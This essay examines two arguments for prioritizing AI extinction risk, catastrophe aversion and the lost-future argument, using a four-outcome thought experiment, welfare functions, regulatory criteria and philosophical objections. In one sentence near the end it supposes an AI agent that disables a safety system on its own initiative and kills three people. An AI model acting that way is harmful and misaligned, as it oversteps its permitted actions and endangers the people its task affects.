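# Catastrophe aversion and the lost-future argument in the case for prioritizing AI extinction risk

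## Two reasons for putting AI extinction first, and four outcomes that separate them

AI extinction risk is the risk that artificial intelligence brings about the end of the human species. AI can also do less severe harm. Diffuse AI harms reach people separately, through many unrelated incidents, such as a medical chatbot missing a heart attack or a driving system misreading a junction. Mass-casualty AI disasters are events that AI causes or enables and that kill very many people but leave survivors who could recover. The probability of extinction is uncertain, but many people in the field do not think it negligible. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate for human extinction, or for similarly permanent and severe disempowerment,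 was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Some people who worry about extinction want governments and AI companies to prioritize it over AI's other harms. They have to justify putting something that may never happen ahead of harms that are already happening, and they commonly use two arguments to do so.

One reason for putting AI extinction first is that deaths count for more when they happen together. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* illustrates this with two examples. The Kaprun train disaster killed 155 people, and Austria held two days of national mourning. Road traffic killed 552 people there in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Someone who thinks policy should follow this reaction probably has what economists call catastrophe aversion. Given two risks with the same expected deaths, they prefer the one whose death toll varies less. For them, an AI system that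 might kill everyone deserves more effort than a set of AI products that will kill the same number on average, because the system would kill either no one or everyone.

The other is the lost-future argument, which holds that extinction is far worse than other disasters because it prevents all later lives and achievements. The philosopher Derek Parfit made it famous by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Leigh puts it in economic terms, saying that output falls after a war or a pandemic and people rebuild, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage. He says that roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far and that trillions more could follow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the related point that most of the loss in such a catastrophe comes from the future that would otherwise have followed, and only a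 small part from the event itself.

People easily confuse the two arguments, because an AI disaster that killed everyone would be both the largest possible cluster of deaths and the end of the future. Everyone now alive will die anyway, nearly all of them within about a century. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) attributes the survival of the species to the spread of these deaths over time, which lets new generations overlap the old. If the same 8 billion deaths happened in one week, the species would end. In that case the clustering itself destroys the future, so a person who recoils from the thought of everyone dying at once cannot tell from that reaction alone which feature provoked it. Separating the two requires cases that have one feature without the other.

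### The four outcomes

Take a world population of 8 billion and four possible outcomes.

1. **Scattered deaths.** 8 million people certainly die, in unrelated incidents.
2. **Mass-casualty disaster.** There is a 1% chance that 800 million people die at once. Humanity then recovers fully.
3. **Extinction.** There is a 0.1% chance that all 8 billion people die.
4. **End of births.** There is a 0.1% chance that nobody can ever have children again, while everyone alive lives out a normal life.

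The percentages are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. We don't know the probabilities of real AI risks. As Stefánsson remarks, experts will guess at the probability of human extinction from AI but would readily accept that this is only a guess.

Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Only deaths that the risk brings forward count, since everyone dies eventually. The scattered deaths, the mass-casualty disaster (a 1% chance of 800 million deaths) and extinction (a 0.1% chance of 8 billion) each come to 8 million expected deaths, while the end of births comes to zero. If the victims are random, each person's risk of dying is also the same in the first three cases, one in a thousand, so nobody has a selfish reason to fear one of them more than another.

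*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses a similar comparison of environmental risks by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third kills 200 for certain. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the first because, he argues, losing two thirds of the US population would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. His comparison doesn't include a case like the end of births, in which the future is lost but nobody dies early, so it can't be used to tell whether a person who fears extinction most is reacting to the deaths or to the loss of what would have come after them.

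The technical meaning of clustering, and so of "scattered", differs from the everyday one. Rheinberger and Treich look only at how many people die in each possible outcome, not at whether the deaths share a cause, a place or a date. Unrelated incidents matter in their framework because they make the total predictable. If each of 8 billion people ran an independent one in a thousand risk of death, the total would average 8 million with a standard deviation of under 3,000, so the toll would be practically certain. A single explosion that was sure to kill 8 million people would count as no more catastrophic. The Kaprun comparison is therefore a little misleading as a guide to the definition. Stefánsson acknowledges this, noting that the definition ranks the risk from trains against the risk from roads and does not directly rank a past train crash against past road deaths.

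In ordinary usage, the word "catastrophe" would probably apply only to the mass-casualty disaster and extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists two thresholds that other writers have proposed for a global catastrophe: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The mass-casualty disaster kills 800 million people, which is exactly 10%. The scattered deaths fall short of both thresholds.

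### How each view ranks them

Someone who goes by expected deaths alone is indifferent between scattered deaths, the mass-casualty disaster and extinction, and sees no reason to prevent the end of births. This indifference to how deaths cluster is called catastrophe neutrality. Rheinberger and Treich show that it follows from both utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and standard cost-benefit analysis, which values a safety measure by the expected deaths it prevents. Someone who is neutral in this way could still support spending heavily to reduce AI extinction risk if the probability is high enough. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on concern for the far future.

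A catastrophe-averse person puts extinction first, then the mass-casualty disaster, then the scattered deaths. This order follows from two steps, each of which keeps the average number of deaths the same but makes the possible tolls more spread out. Replacing 8 million certain deaths with a 1% chance of 800 million deaths and a 99% chance of none gives the mass-casualty disaster. Replacing those 800 million deaths with a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die and a 90% chance that nobody does gives extinction, with a probability of 0.1% (10% of 1%). The end of births comes last because it contains no early deaths to cluster.

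To rank the outcomes by the lost-future argument, suppose that a trillion people would live after us, and that preventing one of those lives is as great a loss as one death now. Both assumptions are open to dispute, especially the second. Under them, the end of births has an expected loss of 0.1% of a trillion, or 1 billion lives. Extinction has the same expected loss plus the 8 million expected deaths of people now alive. The scattered deaths and the mass-casualty disaster stay at 8 million each, since humanity continues after both. The end of births ranks as worse than the scattered deaths whenever the lost future counts for more than 8 billion deaths, a number equal to the current world population.

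| Outcome | Expected deaths | Rank by expected deaths (1 = worst) | Rank by catastrophe aversion | Rank by the lost-future argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered deaths | 8 million | 1, tied | 3 | 3, tied |
| Mass-casualty disaster | 8 million | 1, tied | 2 | 3, tied |
| Extinction | 8 million | 1, tied | 1 | 1 |
| End of births | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2, just behind extinction |

Extinction is worst or tied for worst in every column, so ranking it worst doesn't show which view a person holds. Comparing the mass-casualty disaster with the end of births can, because the two arguments imply opposite rankings. A catastrophe-averse person would much rather face the end of births, while someone moved by the lost future would much rather face the disaster and has no reason to think it worse than scattered accidents with the same expected number of deaths.

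The end of births is also the premise of P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses it in much the same way. He points out that the story does not require anyone to die prematurely, so horror at it cannot be horror at the early deaths of people we love. But he also finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair, and in the novel suicides increase. That would harm people now alive, so a person who cared only about them could still object to the end of births. The example here sets this aside by stipulating that everyone lives a normal life, which may be hard to imagine.

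Writing on AI extinction has mostly dealt with killing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of ways in which everyone might die, explicitly excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and includes an apology in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. A catastrophe-averse reader would not consider it a serious failing, but a reader persuaded by the lost-future argument would consider this kind of extinction nearly as bad as anything in the catalogue.

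### Why each argument can stand without the other

Catastrophe aversion is an attitude to how widely a risk's possible death tolls spread around their average, and it applies when two risks have the same expected deaths. The lost-future argument adds later lives and achievements to the loss from extinction, and then only needs to multiply that loss by its probability. Leigh's lecture gives a formula that works this way. It discounts wellbeing at later dates, multiplies wellbeing at each moment by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction, and takes the expected value of the sum over time, without giving deaths extra weight for happening together.

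So a person can be strictly catastrophe neutral and still regard extinction as by far the worst of the four outcomes. Another person may give no weight to people who do not yet exist, and put extinction first purely because 8 billion deaths would happen at once. A person can also consistently accept both arguments or neither.

One objection is that the distinction between the two arguments depends on reading "deaths" narrowly. Stefánsson notes that "fatalities" in the definition of catastrophe aversion can stand for the loss of any good, possibly for total loss of welfare, and he thinks the definition is plausible only if readers don't take the word too literally. A catastrophe-averse person could then count unborn lives among the losses and move the end of births from the bottom of the list to near the top. That position is coherent, but it combines the two arguments. The end of births moves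 up the list because the person counts future lives, and a catastrophe-neutral person who counted them would move it up too.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction here means the end of the human species, whether or not machines or other beings continue. Much of the literature uses a wider term, existential catastrophe, for an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Greaves gives three examples that don't involve extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction for AI. They use "AI extinction risk" only for the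 biological end of the species, so the deaths of billions would not count if anyone survived. Their "existential AI risk" also covers irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course.

The distinction matters because the lost-future argument applies to the wider term. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential outcome is, since a large and healthy population could permanently lose its influence. As in the case where births end, much of the future's value may be lost even if nobody dies early, so catastrophe aversion may have nothing to apply to. Greaves argues that human extinction, in turn, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other beings, such as AI systems, replaced humans and had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. The four-outcome example assumes that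 no such successors take over.

Two more of its assumptions matter. The first is that the end of births cannot be remedied, so extinction follows roughly a lifetime later. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the loss of the ability to reproduce from completed extinction, because people might still find a remedy while some of them were alive. The second is that humanity fully recovers from the mass-casualty disaster, which would not be guaranteed in a real one. For a case like this, they multiply the probability of the catastrophe by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss. If a disaster that killed 800 million people had a one in ten chance of permanently preventing recovery, its chance of destroying the future would be 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, the same as that of the extinction outcome.

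## The view that deaths count for more when they happen together

Defenders of catastrophe aversion have to explain why a death should matter more because other people die in the same outcome. They usually start with an example in which one large loss seems to do more damage than many small losses with the same total.

### Reasons for giving clustered deaths extra weight

Sunstein's three problems, each with 200 expected deaths, are one such example. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he concludes from them that cost-benefit analysis should give extra weight to catastrophic losses. He also worries that governments will put the one in a million chance of 200 million deaths last, because people often neglect unlikely but severe harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein takes a similar view of risks in general, and thinks extra precautions are sensible when a harm may be irreversible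 or catastrophic.

In a smaller example from Rheinberger and Treich, the US President and Vice President do not travel together. Suppose, unrealistically, that every flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way. Flying separately makes it almost twice as likely that at least one dies but a hundred times less likely that both do, and most people would probably accept that tradeoff.

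It is less clear that the deaths themselves are worse when they happen together. If we replace the two leaders with two strangers whom nobody depends on, there is no obvious reason for them to take different planes. Separating the leaders looked worthwhile because a country needs someone to govern it, and everybody else is harmed if there is no one to do so.

Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only two doctors, Ann and Bob, would be hard to replace. Under one option, exactly one of them dies. Under the other, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Each option has one expected death if we count only the doctors. But if ten villagers would also die for lack of care after losing both doctors, the second option has six expected deaths (half of twelve), while the first still has one. A catastrophe-neutral person who counts everyone will therefore choose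 the first option, without giving any death extra weight.

The same goes for Sunstein's comparison. A count of 200 million leaves out the survivors' poverty and the people who would die afterwards because hospitals, food distribution and government had failed. Once we include these harms, the three problems no longer have equal expected losses, and the first problem also ranks highest by ordinary accounting. Sunstein's point is then about total harm, and a catastrophe-neutral person can agree with it.

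A slightly different reason is that deaths in one place can destroy a community. If a thousand people die in one small town, the town may not survive, nor may its dialect, its congregations and whatever else depended on people living there together, whereas a thousand deaths spread across a country would leave every town intact. Neither a bare count of deaths nor Rheinberger and Treich's measure of clustering captures this loss, since both count a thousand deaths in either case. Counting the community as a further loss captures it better than giving each death more weight.

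Both reasons also depend on there being survivors. If an AI disaster killed 800 million people, more than 7 billion others would have to live with damaged institutions, whereas after extinction nobody would need a hospital or a government. Harm to institutions is therefore a much better reason for extra concern about a mass-casualty disaster than for putting extinction first. Someone could reply that the institutions would have served later generations, but that reply is the lost-future argument.

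The horror of mass death might be a reason that applies to the deaths themselves. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge Richard Posner, in his book *Catastrophe*, estimated the monetary benefit of preventing human extinction in the year 2100. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, to get $336 quadrillion. He chose such a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction; Rheinberger and Treich give the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure as about $8 million. Horror may explain why people would pay more, but it doesn't show that a person who dies alongside billions of others loses more than a person who dies alone.

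Another possible argument for this view draws on ordinary caution about money. Climate economists often treat society as a single person who dislikes risk. A person has good reason to turn down a fair bet on half her savings, because the money she might lose would meet more urgent needs than the money she might win. The equivalent claim about lives is that each further death is a greater loss when fewer people are left. This may be true of what the remaining people can do for one another or for the survival of the species, but it does not seem true of what each person's life is worth to that person.

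Stefánsson's broad reading of "fatalities" would include such harms in the definition, since a loss is often catastrophic because of how much it destabilises a society. But this reading risks double counting. If the total already includes the damage to institutions, anyone who gives extra weight to large totals needs a reason other than that damage.

### The formal definition

Rheinberger and Treich define clustering by comparing distributions of deaths, which give the probability of each possible death toll. One risk is more catastrophic than another if its distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Such a spread moves some probability from a middling toll to both a lower and a higher one, while keeping the average toll the same.

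They state this with concave functions, which are functions whose slope never increases as the number of deaths grows. A distribution d is more catastrophic than a distribution d′ if

E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f,

where E stands for the expected value. Since f(d) = d and f(d) = −d are both concave, the condition can hold only when the two averages are equal. A catastrophe-averse person prefers d′ to d whenever it holds.

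Because the definition requires the comparison to hold for every concave function, it leaves some pairs of risks unranked. Suppose that one risk has a 50% chance of killing two people and otherwise kills nobody. Another has an 88% chance of killing one person, an 11% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing twelve people. Both average one death. The second has the greater variance and the higher worst case, but the first has a much higher chance of killing more than one person. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which is worse. A catastrophe-averse person also cares about the probability of the second worst toll, the third worst and so on, so catastrophe aversion is not the same as wanting the worst possible toll to be as low as it can be.

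The philosopher Martin Peterson, whose definition Stefánsson discusses, instead defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value to the decision-maker falls below some fixed level. Peterson proved that special aversion to catastrophes in this sense violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The proof does not count against catastrophe aversion as Rheinberger and Treich define it, because a person who is averse in their sense can still follow expected utility theory. They can give each death toll a score that rises faster than the toll, then minimize the expected score.

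The definition also has a more practical problem, which Stefánsson considers serious. It needs precise probabilities, and we have only guesses for AI risks. We would have to know that an AI system and a set of everyday products had the same expected number of deaths before we could call the AI system a more catastrophic risk.

### Exponents and the lines that regulators draw

The simplest way to express catastrophe aversion is to raise each possible death toll to a power γ, the aversion exponent, multiply the result by that toll's probability, and add up the products. If γ is 1, the total is just expected deaths. If γ is 2, ten deaths score 100, ten times the combined score of ten outcomes with one death each. If γ is 1.2, ten deaths score about 16 and a thousand deaths score about 4,000. An exponent below 1 makes the formula catastrophe accepting. Most respondents' choices implied catastrophe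 acceptance in two surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review.

Regulators in several European countries use a related device for chemical plants and other hazards. A frequency-number diagram plots how often accidents kill at least d people against d, with both axes logarithmic. The regulator draws a straight line across the diagram and considers a hazard intolerable if its curve goes above the line. The steepness of the line works like an aversion exponent. Suppose the line permits accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years. A slope of 1 then permits accidents with a hundred or more deaths once in 10,000 years, a slope of 1.2 once in about 16,000 years, and a slope of 2 once in 100,000 years.

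Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof by Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander that following one of these lines amounts to judging each option only by the point where its curve does worst against the line. A plant that crosses the line at one point will fail even if it is far safer everywhere else and kills fewer people on average than a plant that passes by staying just under the line everywhere. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria have little theoretical basis.

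Another criterion takes the expected number of deaths and adds the standard deviation of the death toll multiplied by a number greater than 1. It also penalizes spread, but by a different amount, so two regulators who both call themselves catastrophe averse may set very different priorities.

### Deaths in one possible world and deaths in one event

Deaths can "happen together" in two senses. Many deaths can fall in the same possible world, so that the total is very high if things go badly and low if they go well. Rheinberger and Treich's definition uses this sense. Many deaths can also fall in one event, such as a crash, which is the sense used in frequency-number lines, since they count accidents by size. Treich and Rheinberger (2016) start *Catastrophe aversion*, a report on industrial safety, with the event sense, by asking how society regards one major accident compared with many small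 ones that kill the same number of people in total.

The choice between these meanings greatly affects how much weight AI extinction risk gets. The table applies them to outcomes from the four-outcome example and to two further cases: an explosion that is certain to kill 8 million people, and a 10% chance that a widely used AI product has a hidden flaw that would kill 80 million people in separate incidents. Every row has 8 million expected deaths, and scattered deaths score 1 in each column. The scores are illustrative, rest on made-up probabilities, and do not come from the works cited.

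| Outcome | Total deaths scored, γ = 1.2 | Each event scored, γ = 1.2 | Expected deaths plus twice the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain explosion | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Hidden flaw | 1.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Mass-casualty disaster | 2.5 | 60 | 21 |
| Extinction | 4 | 96 | 64 |

The first two columns differ so much because one scores total deaths and the other scores events. When we score total deaths, extinction has 1,000 times the death toll of the scattered deaths and a thousandth of the probability, so the factor is 1,000 to the power 0.2, or about 4. When we score events, each scattered death is an event of size one, so we compare 8 billion deaths with one, and the factor is 8 billion to the power 0.2, or about 96.

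Catastrophe aversion comes much closer to giving AI extinction overwhelming priority if we score events, at least with an exponent this low, but the case for scoring events is weaker. Scoring events makes the certain explosion 24 times as bad as the scattered deaths, although the same number of people are sure to die in both. It also depends on what counts as one event. Stefánsson raises this difficulty for definitions of catastrophe that apply to particular outcomes. We might treat 155 road deaths as a single outcome if they happened because the government raised the speed limit, but it would be more natural to treat them as many if no single decision led to them.

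AI products make the difficulty worse. The deaths from the hidden flaw have one cause but happen in different places and on different days. A regulator will give them no extra weight if it counts incidents, but will treat them as one enormous accident if it counts flaws. Scoring total deaths avoids this problem and gives the flaw some extra weight, because either all of the deaths happen or none do. Harms that look diffuse can therefore still be clustered in the formal sense.

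### Two people and a coin toss

Economists often study the ethics of such choices with social welfare functions, which are formulas that combine each person's wellbeing into one number for society. Rheinberger and Treich compare several of them in a small case that the economist Peter Diamond devised. A coin toss decides what happens to two people, and each person's wellbeing is 1 if they live and 0 if they die.

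- **Situation A:** on heads both people live, and on tails both die.
- **Situation B:** on heads only the first person lives, and on tails only the second does.
- **Situation C:** the first person lives and the second dies, whichever way the coin lands.

The expected number of deaths is one in every situation. B and C always involve exactly one death, while A is the most catastrophic, so a catastrophe-averse function must rank B above A.

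The utilitarian function adds up expected wellbeing and gives 1 in all three situations. Prioritarian functions give more weight to improving the lives of people who are worse off by using a concave function φ, here the square root. An ex ante prioritarian applies φ to each person's expected wellbeing before the coin lands. In A and B both people have an expected wellbeing of one half, so each situation scores 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. In C the expected wellbeings are 1 and 0, so the score is 1. This function scores C lower because C is unfair to the second person, but it gives A and B the same score. So does any function that depends only on each individual's prospects, since those prospects are the same in both.

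An ex post prioritarian applies φ to how people actually end up, adds the results and then averages over the coin toss. In situation A, heads gives 2 and tails gives 0, for an average of 1. B and C always give 1. So this function is also catastrophe neutral.

A function can be sensitive to catastrophe only if it evaluates the whole group's fate in each possible world before averaging across worlds. The economist Marc Fleurbaey does this with the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of wellbeing that would be as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. With the square root, we average the square roots of people's wellbeing and then square the result. Situation A gives 1 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 0.5. In B and C the average of the square roots is always 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25. A scores highest, so the function is catastrophe accepting. This is because it penalizes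 inequality between people, and in A everybody always shares the same fate.

Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber's function can go the other way. For each possible world it calculates

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)],

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's wellbeing and ε is a parameter that the planner chooses, small enough that εu is always less than 1. It then averages across the worlds. B and C score 1 whatever the parameter is, and A scores 1 − ε/2. If ε is 0.5, A scores 0.75 and comes out worst, so the function is catastrophe averse. If ε is −0.5, A scores 1.25 and the function is catastrophe accepting.

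The two functions behave very differently when we apply them to the whole world. Fleurbaey's, again with the square root, gives about 0.998 for the scattered deaths and 0.999 for a 0.1% chance of extinction, so it ranks the risk of extinction as better. Bommier and Zuber's tends the other way. If ε is 0.5, each further survivor adds half as much value as the one before, so ten survivors are worth 99.9% as much as 8 billion. A planner using this function would care almost only about whether a handful of people lived, and would give the mass-casualty disaster hardly any weight. The function gives significant weight to 800 million deaths only if ε is tiny, roughly one divided by the world's population. A planner can therefore get almost any ranking of mass-casualty disasters against extinction by choosing the parameter, and needs an independent reason for that choice.

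Even a catastrophe-averse planner need not spend more on a risk because it is more catastrophic. Rheinberger and Treich model a society that can pay to reduce the damage from a risk. A utilitarian planner's best level of effort depends only on the expected damage, and a catastrophe-averse planner makes more effort against the same risk. But if the risk becomes more catastrophic while the expected damage stays the same, the averse planner's effort can go up or down, depending on the shape of the welfare function. People who call for prioritizing AI extinction risk are claiming that it deserves a larger budget, which does not follow from the claim that the risk is worse.

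### Objections and replies

Ralph Keeney, a specialist in decision analysis, formally defined catastrophe aversion in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) and showed that it conflicts with sharing risk equally. If one person has a 20% chance of dying and another has none, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. Giving each person an independent 10% chance leaves that number unchanged, but it raises the chance that both die from zero to 1% and the chance that nobody dies from 80% to 81%. Equal sharing therefore makes the death toll more variable, so a planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and prefers equal sharing has to be catastrophe accepting. Rheinberger and Treich quote a conclusion by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues that a decision-maker can minimize deaths, equalize risk or avoid catastrophe, but can do only one of the three.

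The main weakness of this objection is that it assumes independent risks. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott describe Keeney's choice as one between the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a population of N and an independent 1 in N risk for everyone. If a fair lottery picks the victim, the first option also gives everyone a 1 in N risk. Like situation B with two people, it shares the risk equally without any chance of a second death. Keeney's planner can't take this into account, because a score based on the number of deaths is the same whether a lottery picked the victim or everybody knew the name in advance.

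Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, consider it unrealistic to assume that risks are independent in real catastrophes, and work out when more correlation between two risks makes the total more catastrophic. For AI extinction, catastrophe aversion mostly stops conflicting with equal risk, because everyone faces the same risk however the deaths cluster, as long as the victims are random. It still conflicts with equality of outcomes, which, as Rheinberger and Treich observe, is greatest when either everybody dies or nobody does. A catastrophe-averse person can reasonably answer that this equality doesn't benefit the people who die.

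Another objection is that catastrophe aversion makes decisions depend on people they don't affect. Suppose that a planner with an exponent of 1.2 must choose between one certain death and a 45% chance of two deaths. If nobody else is in danger, the certain death scores 1 and the gamble about 1.03, so the planner chooses the certain death. Now suppose that a thousand people elsewhere will die whatever the planner does. The curve is almost straight between 1,000 and 1,002 deaths, so the planner now chooses the gamble, because it has 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.

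Rheinberger and Treich trace the problem to non-separability, meaning that the value of one person's fate depends on the fates of others. Any formula that is sensitive to clustering must have some dependence of this kind, but it need not reverse decisions in this way. In Bommier and Zuber's function, people whose fates are certain contribute the same factor to every option, so they don't affect the ranking. The objection is therefore stronger against the exponent formula than against catastrophe aversion in general.

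Catastrophe aversion can also go against what every individual would choose for themselves. If total deaths are scored at an exponent of 1.2, a 0.1% chance of extinction is as bad as about 25 million certain deaths. The planner would let 20 million random people die for certain to remove that chance, which would raise each person's risk of death from 0.1% to 0.25%. Anyone concerned only with their own survival would vote against that trade. If the planner instead applies the exponent to each event separately, the same chance of extinction is as bad as about 765 million certain deaths in separate incidents, or almost one person in ten.

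Catastrophe aversion can violate the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer an option that everyone prefers. One reply is that people choosing for themselves consider only their own odds, while a planner can also see how the outcomes will fall across the population and may have reason to overrule them. But defenders of Fleurbaey's catastrophe-accepting function, which violates the same principle, could say the same thing, so this reply doesn't favour catastrophe aversion in particular. Another reply is that people care about more than their own survival. Many parents would accept a higher risk to themselves to protect their children, and some people might accept one to keep humanity going. If so, everyone might vote for the exchange. But they would be doing it for their children or for the future, which a planner could count directly.

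The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which caring about other people favours clustering deaths. A family of four must fly and has a choice of four aircraft. One aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If each person takes a different aircraft, one is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that nobody does. Each person's risk is 25% either way. Schelling thought that the family should fly together, because this nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement, and that society should encourage it.

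It is sensible for a family to fly together and for the President and Vice President to fly separately, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that clustered deaths are worse. Flying together is more catastrophic in the formal sense in both cases. The advice differs because of the consequences for other people. The family wants to avoid leaving grieving relatives, and the country wants to avoid losing its whole leadership. A catastrophe-averse person might say that clustering is still bad for the family but that grief outweighs it. That is consistent, but it would be more convincing with an example in which clustering seems bad even without any effects on others. In this respect extinction is closer to the family on one plane than to the loss of the two leaders, because it leaves no bereaved relatives, while the scattered deaths would leave millions of grieving families.

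Finally, the social cost of an accident may depend on more than the number of deaths. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), discuss proposals to measure this cost by raising the number of deaths to a power, usually one greater than 1. They draw on several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths is adequate, partly because accidents are also evidence about future risks. An AI agent that kills three people after disabling a safety system on its own initiative may be more alarming than a routine software fault that kills thirty, because other copies of the agent might do the same.

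This is a strong objection to inferring an exponent from the public's reaction to past accidents. If people react more to one big crash than to many small ones, they may be reacting to what they learn from it about the risk of future crashes. A planner can take that information into account by raising the estimated probability of later deaths, without giving any death more weight. Someone who is averse to high totals can accept this and still apply an exponent to the revised estimates, but they can't cite the public's alarm at particular accidents as evidence that the exponent should be above 1.

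## The view that extinction is worst because it ends the future

Defenders of the lost-future argument have to show that what would have come after us matters enough to outweigh a great many deaths now. Under this argument, a death counts the same whether or not others die at the same time.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known version of this view is at the end of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two, but he believed that the difference between the last two was very much greater. The Psychologist describes a survey in which fewer than a quarter of participants agreed with him about a similar set of outcomes.

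Parfit holds that going from 99% of people killed to 100% is worse than going from peace to 99%. If only deaths count, he is plainly wrong. In a world of 8 billion people, going from peace to 99% adds 7.92 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% adds another 80 million. His ranking requires a further loss that only human extinction brings and that is worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

Parfit thought extinction would be so bad because it would prevent most of possible human history. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If this whole possible history lasted a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. He expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent so much happiness. He also expected people to agree if they see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most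 about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries.

### The argument in four premises

Later writers turned Parfit's page into a general case for putting extinction risk first. Its premises are roughly these:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, a very large number of people could live in the future.
2. Their lives would be good on the whole.
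3. It is a loss if people with good lives never get to live.
4. Extinction prevents all of these lives, while humanity would recover from a smaller disaster.

If all four are true, extinction is worse than a disaster of any other size, and how much worse depends mainly on how many people would otherwise live in the future.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) explicitly assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person exists yet. He then supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of normal length. His estimate rises to 10^52 if future minds mostly run on computers.

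Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the best options for a society today are those that do most for the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, ten billion lives in each of the next ten million centuries would total 10^17. Even with only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long, the expected number is 10^14. After allowing for space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24.

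Numbers like these make tiny changes in risk look very valuable. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8). He suggests that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this rule, arguing that many other projects have comparable expected value even for someone who accepts that the far future matters most.

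Defenders usually say less about whether future lives would be good. Bostrom notes that they could be considerably better than the average life today, because disease, poverty and injustice damage so many lives now. In *The Precipice*, a popular statement of the argument, the philosopher Toby Ord also describes what humanity could achieve. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Ord calls this "potential, not prophecy", so a pessimist could accept all of it and still expect the future to go badly. Some pessimists think that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting. Others point to farmed animals, whose suffering may continue for as long as humanity survives.

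The moral premise is easy to confuse with the weaker claim, made by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Most people would probably agree that a death in 2500 is as bad as a death today, but they could still see nothing bad in there being nobody alive in 2500.

### Why it matters whether everyone dies together

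Under the lost-future argument, simultaneous deaths are worse than scattered ones only because, if everyone dies at once, no one is left to have children.

*The Paradox of Doom* has a simple model of this. Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying individually and a 0.1% chance of dying because humanity does. Someone who cares only about themselves will discount next year's consumption by about 1.1%, because both kinds of death are equally final for them. Someone who cares about their whole line of descendants can subtract the birth rate. If births exactly replace individual deaths, the discount rate falls to 0.1%, the risk of extinction alone, because having children can keep a family line going after its members die but not after humanity goes extinct.

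The timing of the deaths doesn't matter in itself. Humanity would still have a future if nearly everyone died in one week but several thousand people survived in shelters and could rebuild. It would lose that future if the population dwindled to nothing over two centuries, even if no single week had an unusual number of deaths.

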